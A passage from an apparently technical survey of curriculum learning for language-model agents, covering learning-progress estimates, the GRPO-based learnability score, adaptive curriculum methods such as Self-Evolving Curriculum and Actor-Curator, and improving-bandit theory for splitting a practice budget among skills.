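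MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success on every type of goal. Online-ALP mostly kept choosing goals it had already met, and got stuck on one type before moving to the next. MAGELLAN began choosing herbivore goals soon after plant goals, because its estimates carried over from one to the other. On goals the agent had never trained on, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average. The average error was 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assumes a success rate of zero for anything new.

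The expert groups still had some advantages. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, so an agent choosing randomly among groups seldom picked one, while MAGELLAN's random choices were impossible goals four times out of five. This mattered most when the agent was making no progress anywhere and had to find something new to learn, which the agent with expert groups did sooner in a test. MAGELLAN's predictions were also poor for the rarest goals, with an average error of 0.30 on unseen carnivores.

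Direct measurement can take many more episodes than the training itself. To get a reliable reference for checking the estimates, Gaven and colleagues ran 2,048 test episodes for each of the five groups after every 1,000 training episodes, or about ten test episodes for each training episode. MAGELLAN came close to this reference without any extra tests.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a large agent. The language model had 248 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Little-Zoo is a toy world where every action has a fixed result and success is easy to check. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the findings to open-ended learning in the real world. The method also depends on similarly worded goals needing similar abilities. The predictor can learn exceptions, as it did with the missing water, but this required training the language model's representation.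 When the researchers froze that representation, the agent got no further than growing plants.

### Reading progress from a model's predictions

Measuring learning progress might take even less compute with a language model. The classic method requires retraining a model after each observation to see whether it has improved. But language models can learn in context, which means they use examples in their input to improve their predictions without any change to their weights. The agent could therefore add the observation to the input and look at the new predictions.

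Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this can't, in general, give an unbiased estimate of information gain. For any reward computed from a finite number of the model's predicted probabilities, there is an environment where the average reward differs from the true information gain. The proof constructs two environments where the average reward is the same but the agent learns different amounts, so no such reward can equal the information gain in both. The theorem applies where events are partly random and each state influences the next, as in most real environments.

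The best practical candidate they found hides one observation from the model and measures how much worse the model then predicts everything that comes later. On average, this equals

$$\text{information gain} + \text{carry-over} - \text{overlap}.$$

The overlap, which is what later observations would have taught the agent anyway, vanishes as the sequence gets longer, but the carry-over remains. For example, an agent that already knows everything about how balls move can still predict a ball's next position better after seeing where it is now, and the agent is rewarded for that improvement as if it were learning.

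The positive half of the result applies when trials are independent, meaning each outcome depends on the action and the hidden rules but not on the previous outcome. Mastermind and many scientific experiments work this way. The carry-over is then zero, and the reward approaches the true information gain from below as the sequence grows. A second reward, based on how much better the model would predict the same observation if it came up again, approaches the true gain from above. Agents trained on either reward kept performing well in the noisy games where seeking surprise did worse than chance.

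A set of separate mathematics problems looks more like the second kind of setting, and a long web search, where each page leads to the next, looks more like the first. But the proofs assume a model whose predictions are exactly what probability theory prescribes, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that large language models are often poorly calibrated. They also warn that a predictor trained on randomly chosen actions gets worse when an agent starts choosing actions for the information they provide. Information gain also doesn't measure competence, since an agent could learn a lot about how a website works and still answer no more questions correctly.

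### Do people track their progress?

*In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (Kaplan and Oudeyer, 2007) proposed that children choose what to play with by looking for activities where their predictions are improving, and that this explains why a toddler suddenly drops a toy car and starts tearing up a magazine. At the time, Kaplan and Oudeyer had robots that behaved this way, but no direct evidence from people.

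In the experiment for *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, 382 people spent 250 rounds guessing which food various cartoon monsters liked. Each of the four activities had its own monster family, and one activity was impossible to learn. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices, using the success rate and the learning progress over the last 15 guesses in each family. For more than 70% of the people, a model with both signals fitted better than a model with either one alone. People seem to rely on the success rate to avoid easy activities, while learning progress helps them leave the impossible one.

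Half of the people were told to learn as much as they could for a test. They learned more on average, but also spent 37% of their time on the monsters whose tastes were random, compared with 23% for those who could do as they liked. The instruction made people seek out difficult activities, and some kept working on the random one, which nobody could learn. It did not change how much weight they gave to learning progress.

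People may also be able to track their progress on a task before they first succeed at it. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last, so their success rate shows no progress, yet each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress. They had 175 students choose which of six potions to work on and find each recipe by trial and error. Each recipe was one of 12 or 24 possible sequences of ingredients, so the researchers could work out how many each student had left to try.

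A model that combined performance with this count best described about 63% of the students, while one that combined performance with ordinary learning progress best described about 12%. Most students favoured unsolved potions with few recipes left to try. This was easy to track because the feedback was always right and there were few enough recipes to count. An agent debugging a program could do something similar by listing the causes it has ruled out. A skill such as writing a proof has no such list, and Molinaro and colleagues say that latent progress still lacks a general definition.

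## Should an agent practise tasks it solves about half the time?

Measuring learning progress reliably takes many test attempts. A rule that needs fewer attempts uses only the agent's current success rate and gives the most practice to tasks it solves about half the time. The intuition is that the agent has nothing left to learn from a task it always solves, and that a task it never solves is too hard for now. The way developers usually train language models also gives a more precise reason for this rule.

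### Where the half comes from

In group-based reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares the attempts with one another. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73.

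If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight fail. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) point out in *Manifold Bandits* that the computing time spent on such a problem is wasted.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, work out how strong the signal is between these extremes. The advantage multiplies each attempt's effect on the weights, so its average size is a rough measure of how far a problem moves the model. Let $p$ be the chance of success. In a large group the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each success then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Successes make up a share $p$ of the attempts, so they add $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to the average size of the advantage. Failures are larger or smaller individually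 but add the same amount in total, which makes the average

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is the learnability score. It costs almost nothing, because training computes the advantages anyway.

| Success rate | Learnability score | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.2 | 8% |

With small groups, the signal is weaker than the formula gives when the success rate is near 0 or 1. At a success rate of 0.99, a group of eight usually contains no failures, and the average advantage is about 0.05 instead of the formula's 0.2.

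The score also has to be calculated for each problem separately. An agent that solves 50% of its code repairs might solve each one half the time, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. The overall success rate gives a score of 1 in both cases, but in the second case no individual problem produces any signal.

### The coin-flip problem

Suppose the agent's task is to predict flips of a fair coin. The agent's success rate will stay at 50%, so the task will always have the highest possible score, and an agent that followed the score would keep practising it even though there is nothing to learn.

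The score fails here because it measures the size of each attempt's push on the weights, not its direction. On the coin task, the attempts that happen to be right push in no consistent direction, so the pushes cancel out on average. *DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that the average absolute advantage reflects how much a model can still improve, but one step reverses an inequality. The average size of the separate pushes is an upper bound on the size of the average push, and the proof uses it as a lower bound.

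Learning progress does not have this flaw. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a study of agents in Minecraft, measures progress as the gap between a fast and a slow running average of the success rate. The gap closes once the success rate settles at any level. More trials also reduce false progress caused by noise, but they do not lower the coin's learnability score.

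Success on real tasks can depend partly on chance. An agent that guesses the answers to yes/no research questions is right about half the time. If the people grading its writing disagree so much that their verdicts are close to random, writing also gets a high score under a rule that favours tasks solved about half the time.

There is another difficulty for an agent dividing its time among broad skills. After the first month of the running example, its success rates lie between 27% and 70%. The score is nearly flat over that range:

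| Skill | Success rate | Score | Hours by score | Hours by learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64% | 0.96 | 193 | 83 |
| Code repair | 61% | 0.98 | 196 | 248 |
| Web research | 43% | 0.99 | 199 | 124 |
| Writing | 70% | 0.92 | 184 | 0 |
| Clarification | 27% | 0.89 | 178 | 496 |

Dividing the 950 hours by score is therefore almost the same as dividing them equally. Clarification, which improved most in the first month, gets the fewest hours. The score is more useful for choosing problems within a skill, where many problems have success rates close to 0 or 1.

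### What happens when training follows the score

Self-Evolving Curriculum, a method by Chen, Lu and colleagues, sorts training problems into categories, usually by difficulty. It keeps a running average of the absolute advantage in each category and uses a simple bandit rule to draw more problems from those with a high average. The researchers trained two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out who owns what from a list of clues, and in ARC-1D puzzles, it infers a rule from three examples.

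For the puzzles, the models trained on the three easiest levels. On new problems from those levels, the method beat random sampling by at most three percentage points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a harder level of each puzzle and on three mathematics tests. "Ordered" means a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

| Test | 3B random | 3B ordered | 3B adaptive | 7B random | 7B ordered | 7B adaptive |
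|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| AMC22-23 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| AIME24 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

The smaller model improved clearly on the puzzles. With the larger model, random sampling did better on Countdown, ARC-1D and MATH500. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs less guidance because it can already tackle the harder problems. They report a 33% gain for the smaller model on AIME24, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to less than one extra problem solved.

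Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of an agent with several skills. They trained the smaller model on all three puzzles at once, treating each combination of puzzle and difficulty as a separate category. On the harder level, the adaptive method scored 31.2% on Zebra and 32.7% on ARC-1D, compared with 25.4% and 25.1% for random sampling. The two methods scored almost the same on Countdown, but under random sampling, performance on Countdown collapsed partway through training, which did not happen with the adaptive method.

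DUMP uses the same signal but adds a bonus for sources it has rarely sampled. On a mixture of 15 sets of logic problems, it raised the average test reward from 0.90 to 1.17, where a right answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1.5. That is roughly a rise from 69% to 76% correct, although performance fell on four of the sets. On mathematics, the average reward rose from −0.59 to −0.43, or from about 26% to 31% correct. Wang and colleagues also tried always picking the source with the highest score, but that version settled on a single source early and did worse on the hardest puzzles.

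### Rewarding improvement instead

*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with an estimate of how much the model has just improved. After each training step, the method checks whether the updated model has become more likely to produce the attempts that did well and less likely to produce those that did badly. A second, smaller language model learns to predict this improvement from the text of a problem and chooses what to train on next. The estimate resembles learning progress over a single step and requires no separate test.

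They compared this method with random sampling, Self-Evolving Curriculum and Prompt Curriculum Learning, which predicts success rates and selects problems near 50%. The table shows the best score each method reached within 100 training steps of a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Random | Self-Evolving Curriculum | Near 50% | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
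| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME24 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Selecting problems the agent solves about half the time beat random sampling only on Countdown. Actor-Curator did best on four of the five tests, though its lead on AIME24 was nine problems to seven, and random sampling did best on the fifth, MATH500. Actor-Curator did worse when Gu and colleagues replaced their signal with the absolute advantage, so the choice of signal seems to matter. The method added about 9% to the training time.

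Actor-Curator can probably also be misled by tasks the model solves by luck. It estimates improvement from the same attempts the model has just trained on. If some of those were lucky guesses, the model becomes more likely to repeat them, which would count as improvement. Testing the model on fresh problems would avoid this, but the learnability score was meant to make that extra testing unnecessary.

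Li, Chen and Lu (2026) directly tested staying near medium difficulty in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*. They trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and re-estimated each problem's difficulty as the model improved. A version that always used medium problems scored 64.5% on the test. Another version started with easy problems and moved in stages to ones slightly harder than medium, and it scored 65.9%. Going one stage further lowered the score to 64.1%. These are averages of three runs on one dataset, and the staged version also differed by starting with easy problems, so the results are only weak evidence for practising tasks slightly harder than those the agent solves half the time. They do show that the problems with the largest training signal need not produce the best final model.

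The types of problem that training covers also matter. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie and colleagues grouped about 17,000 mathematics problems by the similarity of the model's internal representations of them. Their method favours groups with mixed results but spreads practice across groups that look equally promising. Adaptive methods, including one that used difficulty alone, raised the share of problems with a useful signal by about 40% over random sampling, and the models learned the training set faster.

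On separate tests, however, no method did best on every test. One method kept drawing problems until every problem in the batch had mixed results. It had the strongest signal but did poorly on Chinese mathematics tests, probably because its way of filling batches left out rarer types of problem. The learnability score also doesn't account for how much a problem matters, so an agent can practise efficiently on things its users seldom need.

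### Why a fixed order often makes no difference

The results for the older idea of practising easy tasks before hard ones are weaker. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained six models with up to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, whose difficulty was set by the number of reasoning steps or other components. They compared random sampling with four fixed schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy. With the same number of training updates for each, no schedule had a consistent advantage.

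In one case, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on problems that combine up to ten quantities. It solved 4% of the ten-quantity problems before training and 94% afterwards, whether the problems came in random order or from easy to hard. On problems with 16 or more quantities, which it had never practised, it solved 53% after training in random order and 52% after training from easy to hard.

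These results do not contradict those for adaptive methods, because a fixed schedule moves on at a set time whether or not the model is ready. When Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 problems through training, many became easier and then harder again, so a ranking made at the start went out of date. In the Self-Evolving Curriculum results table, the fixed order also did worse than random sampling on several tests. Mordig and colleagues say that adaptive methods could give different results from the schedules they tested.

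They also measured the level the models finally reached, and note that a curriculum might instead affect how fast models learn. Actor-Curator's clearest advantage is that it reaches a comparable level up to 80% faster. Its comparison stops at 100 steps, so a method that only speeds up learning would also look better. An agent with a limited monthly budget may care about speed even if random practice would eventually reach the same level.

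How many attempts an agent can save by selecting problems depends on how many random practice wastes. If 60% of randomly chosen problems give mixed results, perfect selection can yield the same number of useful problems with at most 40% fewer attempts, but if only 1% do, it can yield them with up to 99% fewer. This may be why stronger models sometimes gain less from selection on a given set of problems, although random practice would also waste their time if most of the set had become too easy.

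The best order of practice also depends on the kind of task. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) trained models on worked examples instead of rewards. Easy to hard was best for Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4% for random order), random order was best for programming (60.7% against 58.0%), and a mixture of the two was best for mathematics. They attribute the difference to how far practice on hard problems also maintains performance on easy ones. Model size may matter as well. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) studied the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text. They found that ordering made training more stable mainly in very small models, and that the differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters.

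### When the hardest tasks are out of reach

A curriculum can make an enormous difference when the agent almost never succeeds at the task it wants to learn. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, state the condition exactly. Let $N(b \mid a)$ be the number of samples a learner needs to get from ability $a$ to ability $b$. Training through stages $1,\dots,L$, starting from ability 0, takes fewer samples than training directly on the final task if and only if

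$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} N(\ell \mid \ell-1) < N(L \mid 0).$$

This is close to a definition, but they also prove how large the difference can be. Suppose a solution needs a chain of $k$ correct choices, each from about $d$ options. The chance of guessing the whole chain shrinks by a factor of about $d$ with every extra choice. In their simplified model, training only on the full task takes at least about $d^{2k+2}$ samples, while adding one choice at a time takes at most about $(k+1)d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first number grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the second grows roughly in proportion to it.

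One experiment tested this on a puzzle with eight bits, each 0 or 1. The model has to say whether the sum of three particular bits is odd, without being told which three. When trained in stages, it learned the puzzle from 76 samples. Direct training took about 1.6 million. A model that uses the wrong bits still gets the right answer half the time, so the puzzle's learnability score is close to the maximum from the start, even while direct training makes almost no progress.

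The theorem compares training in stages with training on the full task alone. In the experiments of Mordig and colleagues, random sampling included easy problems throughout, and the models already solved some of the hardest training problems. The models could therefore build up from easier problems in either order. The theorem supports including intermediate steps, which a random mixture may also provide.

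The learner with stages also had more help, either a reward for a correct intermediate result or a hint containing the first part of the solution. This kind of help could get an agent through the start of skill C, where the first two hours of practice gain nothing. The learnability score and learning progress are both zero there, so an agent guided by either would have no reason to begin. If the agent can get a reward for the first of the four techniques a proof needs, practice can produce a signal long before the first complete proof. But a person or program must be able to check that technique separately.

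## How should the budget be split when the returns are unknown?

An agent that doesn't know its learning curves has to practise a skill to find out whether practice is worthwhile. If it tries doubtful skills too little, it may drop a good one after a single bad month, but if it tries them too much, it wastes effort gathering information that no longer changes its decisions. In bandit theory, this is the trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far).

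### The template most methods use

The agent works in short blocks, picks one skill for each block, and keeps a running average $Q_i$ of what practice on skill $i$ has paid. After a block with payoff $r$, it updates the average for the skill it practised:

$$Q_i \leftarrow \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\,Q_i.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old results lose weight in the average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest block counts for half of the average and the one before it for a quarter. Chen and colleagues use this update in Self-Evolving Curriculum because the payoffs keep changing as the model learns.

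To pick the next skill, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use the rule

$$P(i) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[Q_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i+1}}\Big]\right).$$

$n_i$ is the number of blocks given to skill $i$, so the second term is a bonus for skills the agent has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its size. The exponential, called a softmax, turns the totals into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent favours the skill with the highest total. The payoff $r$ can be learning progress, the learnability score or any other signal.

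Suppose the five-skill agent divides its 950 hours of practice into 19 blocks of 50 hours. In its first month it spent 190 hours, or about four blocks, on each skill, and its average gains per block were 0.5 points in mathematics, 1.6 in code repair, 0.8 in web research, 0 in writing and 3.2 in clarification. Let $\alpha = 0.5$, $c = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, and assume the agent can measure its gains exactly.

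The first draw lands on clarification, which now gains only 1 point. Its average falls from 3.2 to 2.1. The second draw lands on code repair, which gains 2 points, and its average rises from 1.6 to 1.8. The chances of being next change as follows:

| Skill | Before the first block | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Code repair | 14% | 28% | 31% |
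| Web research | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Writing | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Clarification | 71% | 43% | 42% |

Dividing the month in proportion to past gains gave writing no hours. With random draws, writing has about a 6% chance of getting each block. If the third draw picks writing and it gains 2 points, that chance more than doubles, to 13%. But if the chance stays at about 6%, writing has roughly a one in three chance of getting nothing in a month of 19 blocks.

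The bonus matters more as the difference between the counts grows. Once clarification has had 20 blocks and writing still only four, the agent would pick writing 1.6 times as often as clarification if their averages were equal. The temperature has a larger effect. With $\tau = 0.25$, the chance of picking clarification for the first block would be 99.8%. Yang and colleagues chose a fairly high temperature of 0.85 so that the bonus could bring neglected domains back. They also begin each pass through the data with a few rounds in which every domain gets a turn, so that none is left out by bad luck.

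### What the early experiments found

Two papers from 2017 introduced this approach to neural networks. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used a bandit algorithm called Exp3.S, designed for payoffs that may change in any way. It divides each payoff by the chance the task had of being picked, to make up for the times the task was passed over. A payoff of 1 from a task with a 5% chance therefore counts as 20. The algorithm also spread 5% of the selection probability evenly over all tasks.

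In one experiment, a network had to copy a sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times, which made 169 tasks. When the best progress signal for that experiment was used to choose tasks, the network learned the hardest one about twice as fast as when tasks were chosen at random. A network trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. But on 20 types of simple question, only two of the signals clearly beat random choice.

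Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, used the running average above, with either a softmax or an occasional random pick. Their agent learned to cross Minecraft mazes of up to four rooms about as well as one that followed a hand-tuned schedule, while an agent that practised only the largest maze made no progress. They had poor results with algorithms from the same family as Exp3.S, and attribute this to the algorithms assuming nothing about the payoffs, which usually change smoothly during learning.

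Both groups were surprised by how well an even split did. Graves and colleagues suggest that the tasks a network is learning fastest also cause the largest changes to its weights, so an even split already emphasises them.

A bandit can also react too late. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) followed an agent through three tasks of increasing difficulty. Early on, no task had shown progress, so a method based on that of Matiisen and colleagues split the training about evenly. The two harder tasks got 66% of it, although the agent couldn't yet do the easiest, which was unlocking a door. Around step 500,000, the method was spending 90% of the training on two tasks the agent had already learned.

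### When picking an arm changes its payoff

Standard bandit guarantees don't cover this problem, because practising a skill changes its reward. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of arm whose rewards change. A *restless* arm changes with time, whether or not the agent pulls it, and a *rested* arm changes only when the agent pulls it. Skills are mostly rested, though training on one skill can also change another. An *improving bandit* is a rested bandit whose arms give higher rewards the more often the agent has pulled them. Many papers call it a *rising bandit*, usually with the added condition that each pull raises the reward by no more than the last one did.

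Ordinary regret can be badly misleading here. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work by Hoda Heidari and colleagues. One arm always pays 0.1, and the other pays $i/T$ on its $i$-th pull, where $T$ is the total number of pulls. If $T = 1{,}000$, an agent that always pulls the steady arm earns 100. Its regret is zero when measured against the payoffs available at each step, because the next pull of the other arm would always have paid only 0.001. Yet an agent that pulled the rising arm from the start would have earned about 500.

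It is fairer to compare a method with the best *policy*, counting the payoffs that policy would have created for itself. By this standard, no method can avoid a large loss, even with just two arms. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives an example in which both arms start at 0 and rise at the same rate until halfway through the horizon, when one levels off at a payoff of 1/2 and the other continues to 1.

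With 1,000 pulls, the better arm earns about 500 in total and the other about 375. The agent can't tell them apart until it has pulled one of them more than 500 times, which leaves fewer than 500 pulls. If it has been pulling the worse arm, switching would mean starting the other at its lowest payoff and finishing with a total of about 250, so the agent does better to stay and lose 125. If the arms are in random order, the average loss is at least about 62, one sixteenth of the horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles the loss, so the loss per pull stays the same. In an ordinary bandit with fixed payoffs, good methods lose less per pull as the horizon grows.

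### How bad it can get with many arms

Since some loss is unavoidable, theorists ask what fraction of the best possible total an agent can guarantee. For example, an agent might have 16 arms and 1,600 pulls. For the first 400 pulls of any arm, the reward on the $t$-th pull is $t/1{,}600$. After that, the reward stays at 1/4 for 15 of the arms, while for one arm, chosen at random, it keeps rising at the same rate to 1.

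The arms look alike for 400 pulls, and the agent has time to try at most four of them that long, so its probability of finding the good arm is at most one quarter. Pulling only the good arm earns about 800, and pulling only one of the others earns about 350. If the agent earned the full 800 whenever it found the good arm, it would average at most about 460. Its actual average would be lower, because it would use some pulls on other arms before finding the good one. Picking one arm at random and staying with it averages about 380.

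Blum and Ravichandran consider $k$ arms and a budget of $T$ pulls, where one arm keeps improving and the others level off after $T/\sqrt{k}$ pulls each. They prove that any method earns at most $3/\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible total on some such instance. The bound is weak for 16 arms, at 75%, but falls to 3% for 10,000 arms.

A deterministic method, one that makes no random choices, can do much worse if an opponent who knows the method designs the arms. The opponent first works out which arms the method would pull if every arm leveled off after 100 pulls, at a payoff of 1/16. With 1,600 pulls over 16 arms, at least one arm gets 100 pulls or fewer, and the opponent makes that one the good arm, whose payoff keeps rising. The method never pulls it enough to get more than 1/16 per pull, so it earns at most 100 out of a possible 800. In general, this fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/k$,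 where $k$ is the number of arms. Choosing at random helps because the opponent can't predict which arms the agent will pull.

### Methods with a guarantee

Blum and Ravichandran's own method, random round-robin, nearly matches their bound:

1. Pick an arm at random from those not yet tried.
2. Keep pulling it as long as its $t$-th pull pays at least $m\,t/T$, where $m$ is the final payoff of the best arm.
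3. When it falls below that line, drop it for good and go back to the first step.

The line runs from 0 to the best arm's final reward. With diminishing returns, the best arm's curve never falls below this line, so the agent never drops that arm. Any arm that falls below the line has already given a reasonable reward for the pulls it took. On average, the method collects at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best total reward.

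This method requires the agent to know $m$, the best arm's final payoff, which it usually doesn't. When $m$ is unknown, the method spends half of the budget to estimate it roughly. With 16 arms and 1,600 pulls, it pulls each arm 50 times, works out a range for $m$ and guesses a value within it. The method's guarantee then weakens by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $k$.

*Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (Li, 2026) shows that this extra factor is unnecessary. Li's method spends half of the budget trying about $\sqrt{k}$ randomly chosen arms, and the other half on the one with the highest reward at the end of its trial. With 16 arms and 1,600 pulls, it tries four arms for 200 pulls each, then pulls the best of them 800 times. It compares the arms only with one another, so it doesn't need $m$. On average it earns at least $1/(4\sqrt{3k})$ of the best total.

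An agent that picks one of $k$ arms at random and never switches is guaranteed $1/k$ on average, because it picks the best arm with that probability. Li's guarantee is higher only when there are more than 48 arms. Li's method may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but an agent with five skills has no theoretical reason to prefer it to a random pick.

Real learning curves are often kinder than the ones in these proofs, which rise in a straight line. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, assume that every arm satisfies

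$$f_i(t) \ge f_i(T)\,(t/T)^{\beta}$$

for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, where $f_i(t)$ is the payoff of the $t$-th pull. With $\beta = 0.5$, an arm must reach at least half of its final payoff in the first quarter of the horizon. The agent can then raise the line in step two to match and drop poor arms sooner. The loss factor falls from about $\sqrt{k}$ to about $k^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. For 1,000 arms and $\beta = 0.5$, that is 10 instead of 32, leaving constants aside.

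An agent that sets $\beta$ too low may drop the best arm. Blum and colleagues suggest choosing $\beta$ from the learning curves of similar past problems, if the agent has them. Ravichandran reports that the setting made little difference on most of the 27 datasets in a test using the learning curves of 22 machine-learning algorithms. Li shows that when payoffs have no noise, an agent that knows neither $\beta$ nor $m$ can do about as well as one that knows both, up to a constant. When payoffs are noisy, an agent that knows neither loses some performance, and the loss grows slowly with the number of arms.

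### Specialise or spread?

All these guarantees assume that the agent earns the current payoff of whichever arm it pulls. Under that assumption, the best plan in hindsight is to pull a single arm throughout, as Li shows in a short proof. Since an arm's payoffs never fall, its average payoff over the first few pulls can't exceed its average over the whole horizon. An agent that divides its pulls collects only the early payoffs of several arms, so its average can't exceed that of the best arm played throughout. The proof doesn't require diminishing returns.

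This would suit an agent that earns money from each job and gets better at the kind of job it does. The five-skill agent has a different objective, the weighted sum of its competences at the end of the month. Skills A and B from the ideal learner's problem show how much the difference matters. Successive hours of practice add 20, 10, 5 and 2 points to A, and 12, 11, 10 and 9 to B. Suppose both skills start at zero, and that under the first objective each hour earns an amount equal to the competence the agent has reached in the skill it is practising.

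| Hours on A and B | Total paid along the way | Sum of final competences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 110 | 42 |
| 1 and 3 | 88 | 53 |
| 2 and 2 | 85 | 53 |
| 3 and 1 | 97 | 47 |
| 4 and 0 | 122 | 37 |

Spending all four hours on A is the best plan under the first objective and the worst under the second. An agent that used an improving-bandits method to choose its skills would be solving the wrong problem, even if the method worked well.

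The template at the start of this section can serve the second objective if the payoff is the *gain* in competence. Matiisen and colleagues point out that these gains add up. For example, if the mathematics score rises from 62 to 64 and then to 67, the payoffs of 2 and 3 sum to the total rise of 5. Maximising the sum of gains over all skills therefore maximises the sum of final scores. This no longer holds exactly for absolute progress, because a skill that drops 6 points and then recovers them yields a payoff of 12 for no net gain.

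Measuring the payoff as a gain also makes the bandit problem easier. If returns diminish, each block spent on a skill adds less than the one before. This is called a rotting bandit. The agent can tell from recent payoffs when a skill has become worse than the others, and can leave it after a small loss. If payoffs were rising, the agent would have to guess how much more they might rise. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* proves that the expected loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{kT}$ for $k$ skills and $T$ blocks, so the loss per block shrinks as the horizon grows. For five skills and 19 blocks, $\sqrt{kT}$ is about 10, so the bound is a weak guarantee within a single month.

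Skill C breaks this rule because its gains rise before they fall. Its first two hours gain nothing, and its third gains 45 points. Metelli and colleagues prove that some such condition on the curves is necessary. Without one, every method loses an amount proportional to the horizon on some problems with only two arms. The agent either gives up on an arm that was about to improve or stays with one that never does.

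The choice is also harder when skills share parts. *Combinatorial Rising Bandits* (Song, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that choose combinations of abilities, such as grasping and lifting, and improve at each ability they use. Even when the agent earns a reward at every step, sticking to a single combination may no longer be the best plan. The agent can do better by starting with a mix of abilities that are good early and abilities that become good later, then moving to the later ones. If the reward is the sum of the rewards from each ability, a single combination is best again.

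### When only the winner counts

An agent may care only about which option is best at the end of the search, not about the payoffs during it. For example, it might try five training methods for mathematics and then use just one of them. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2024) studies this objective.

This approach uses diminishing returns to set an upper limit on the score each method could reach. Suppose the agent has a budget of 20 blocks. One method has had five blocks, has reached 60%, and gained 1 point from its last block. Even if it got the other 15 blocks, it would gain at most 1 point from each, so it couldn't pass 75%. Another method has also had five blocks and has reached only 50%, but it gained 3 points from its last block, so it could reach 95%. The agent tries the second method next because its limit is higher, even though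 its current score is lower.

Noise makes these projections unreliable. If the agent overestimates the last gain by 1 point, the projected ceiling after another 15 blocks is 15 points too high. Mussi and colleagues therefore average over a window of recent results and add a margin for uncertainty. They also prove that no method can consistently identify the best arm if the budget is too small.

The best choice can also change with the budget. A is ahead of B after three hours, at 35 points to 33, but behind after four, at 37 to 42. An agent that compares its options after a short trial will tend to choose those that improve quickly at first.

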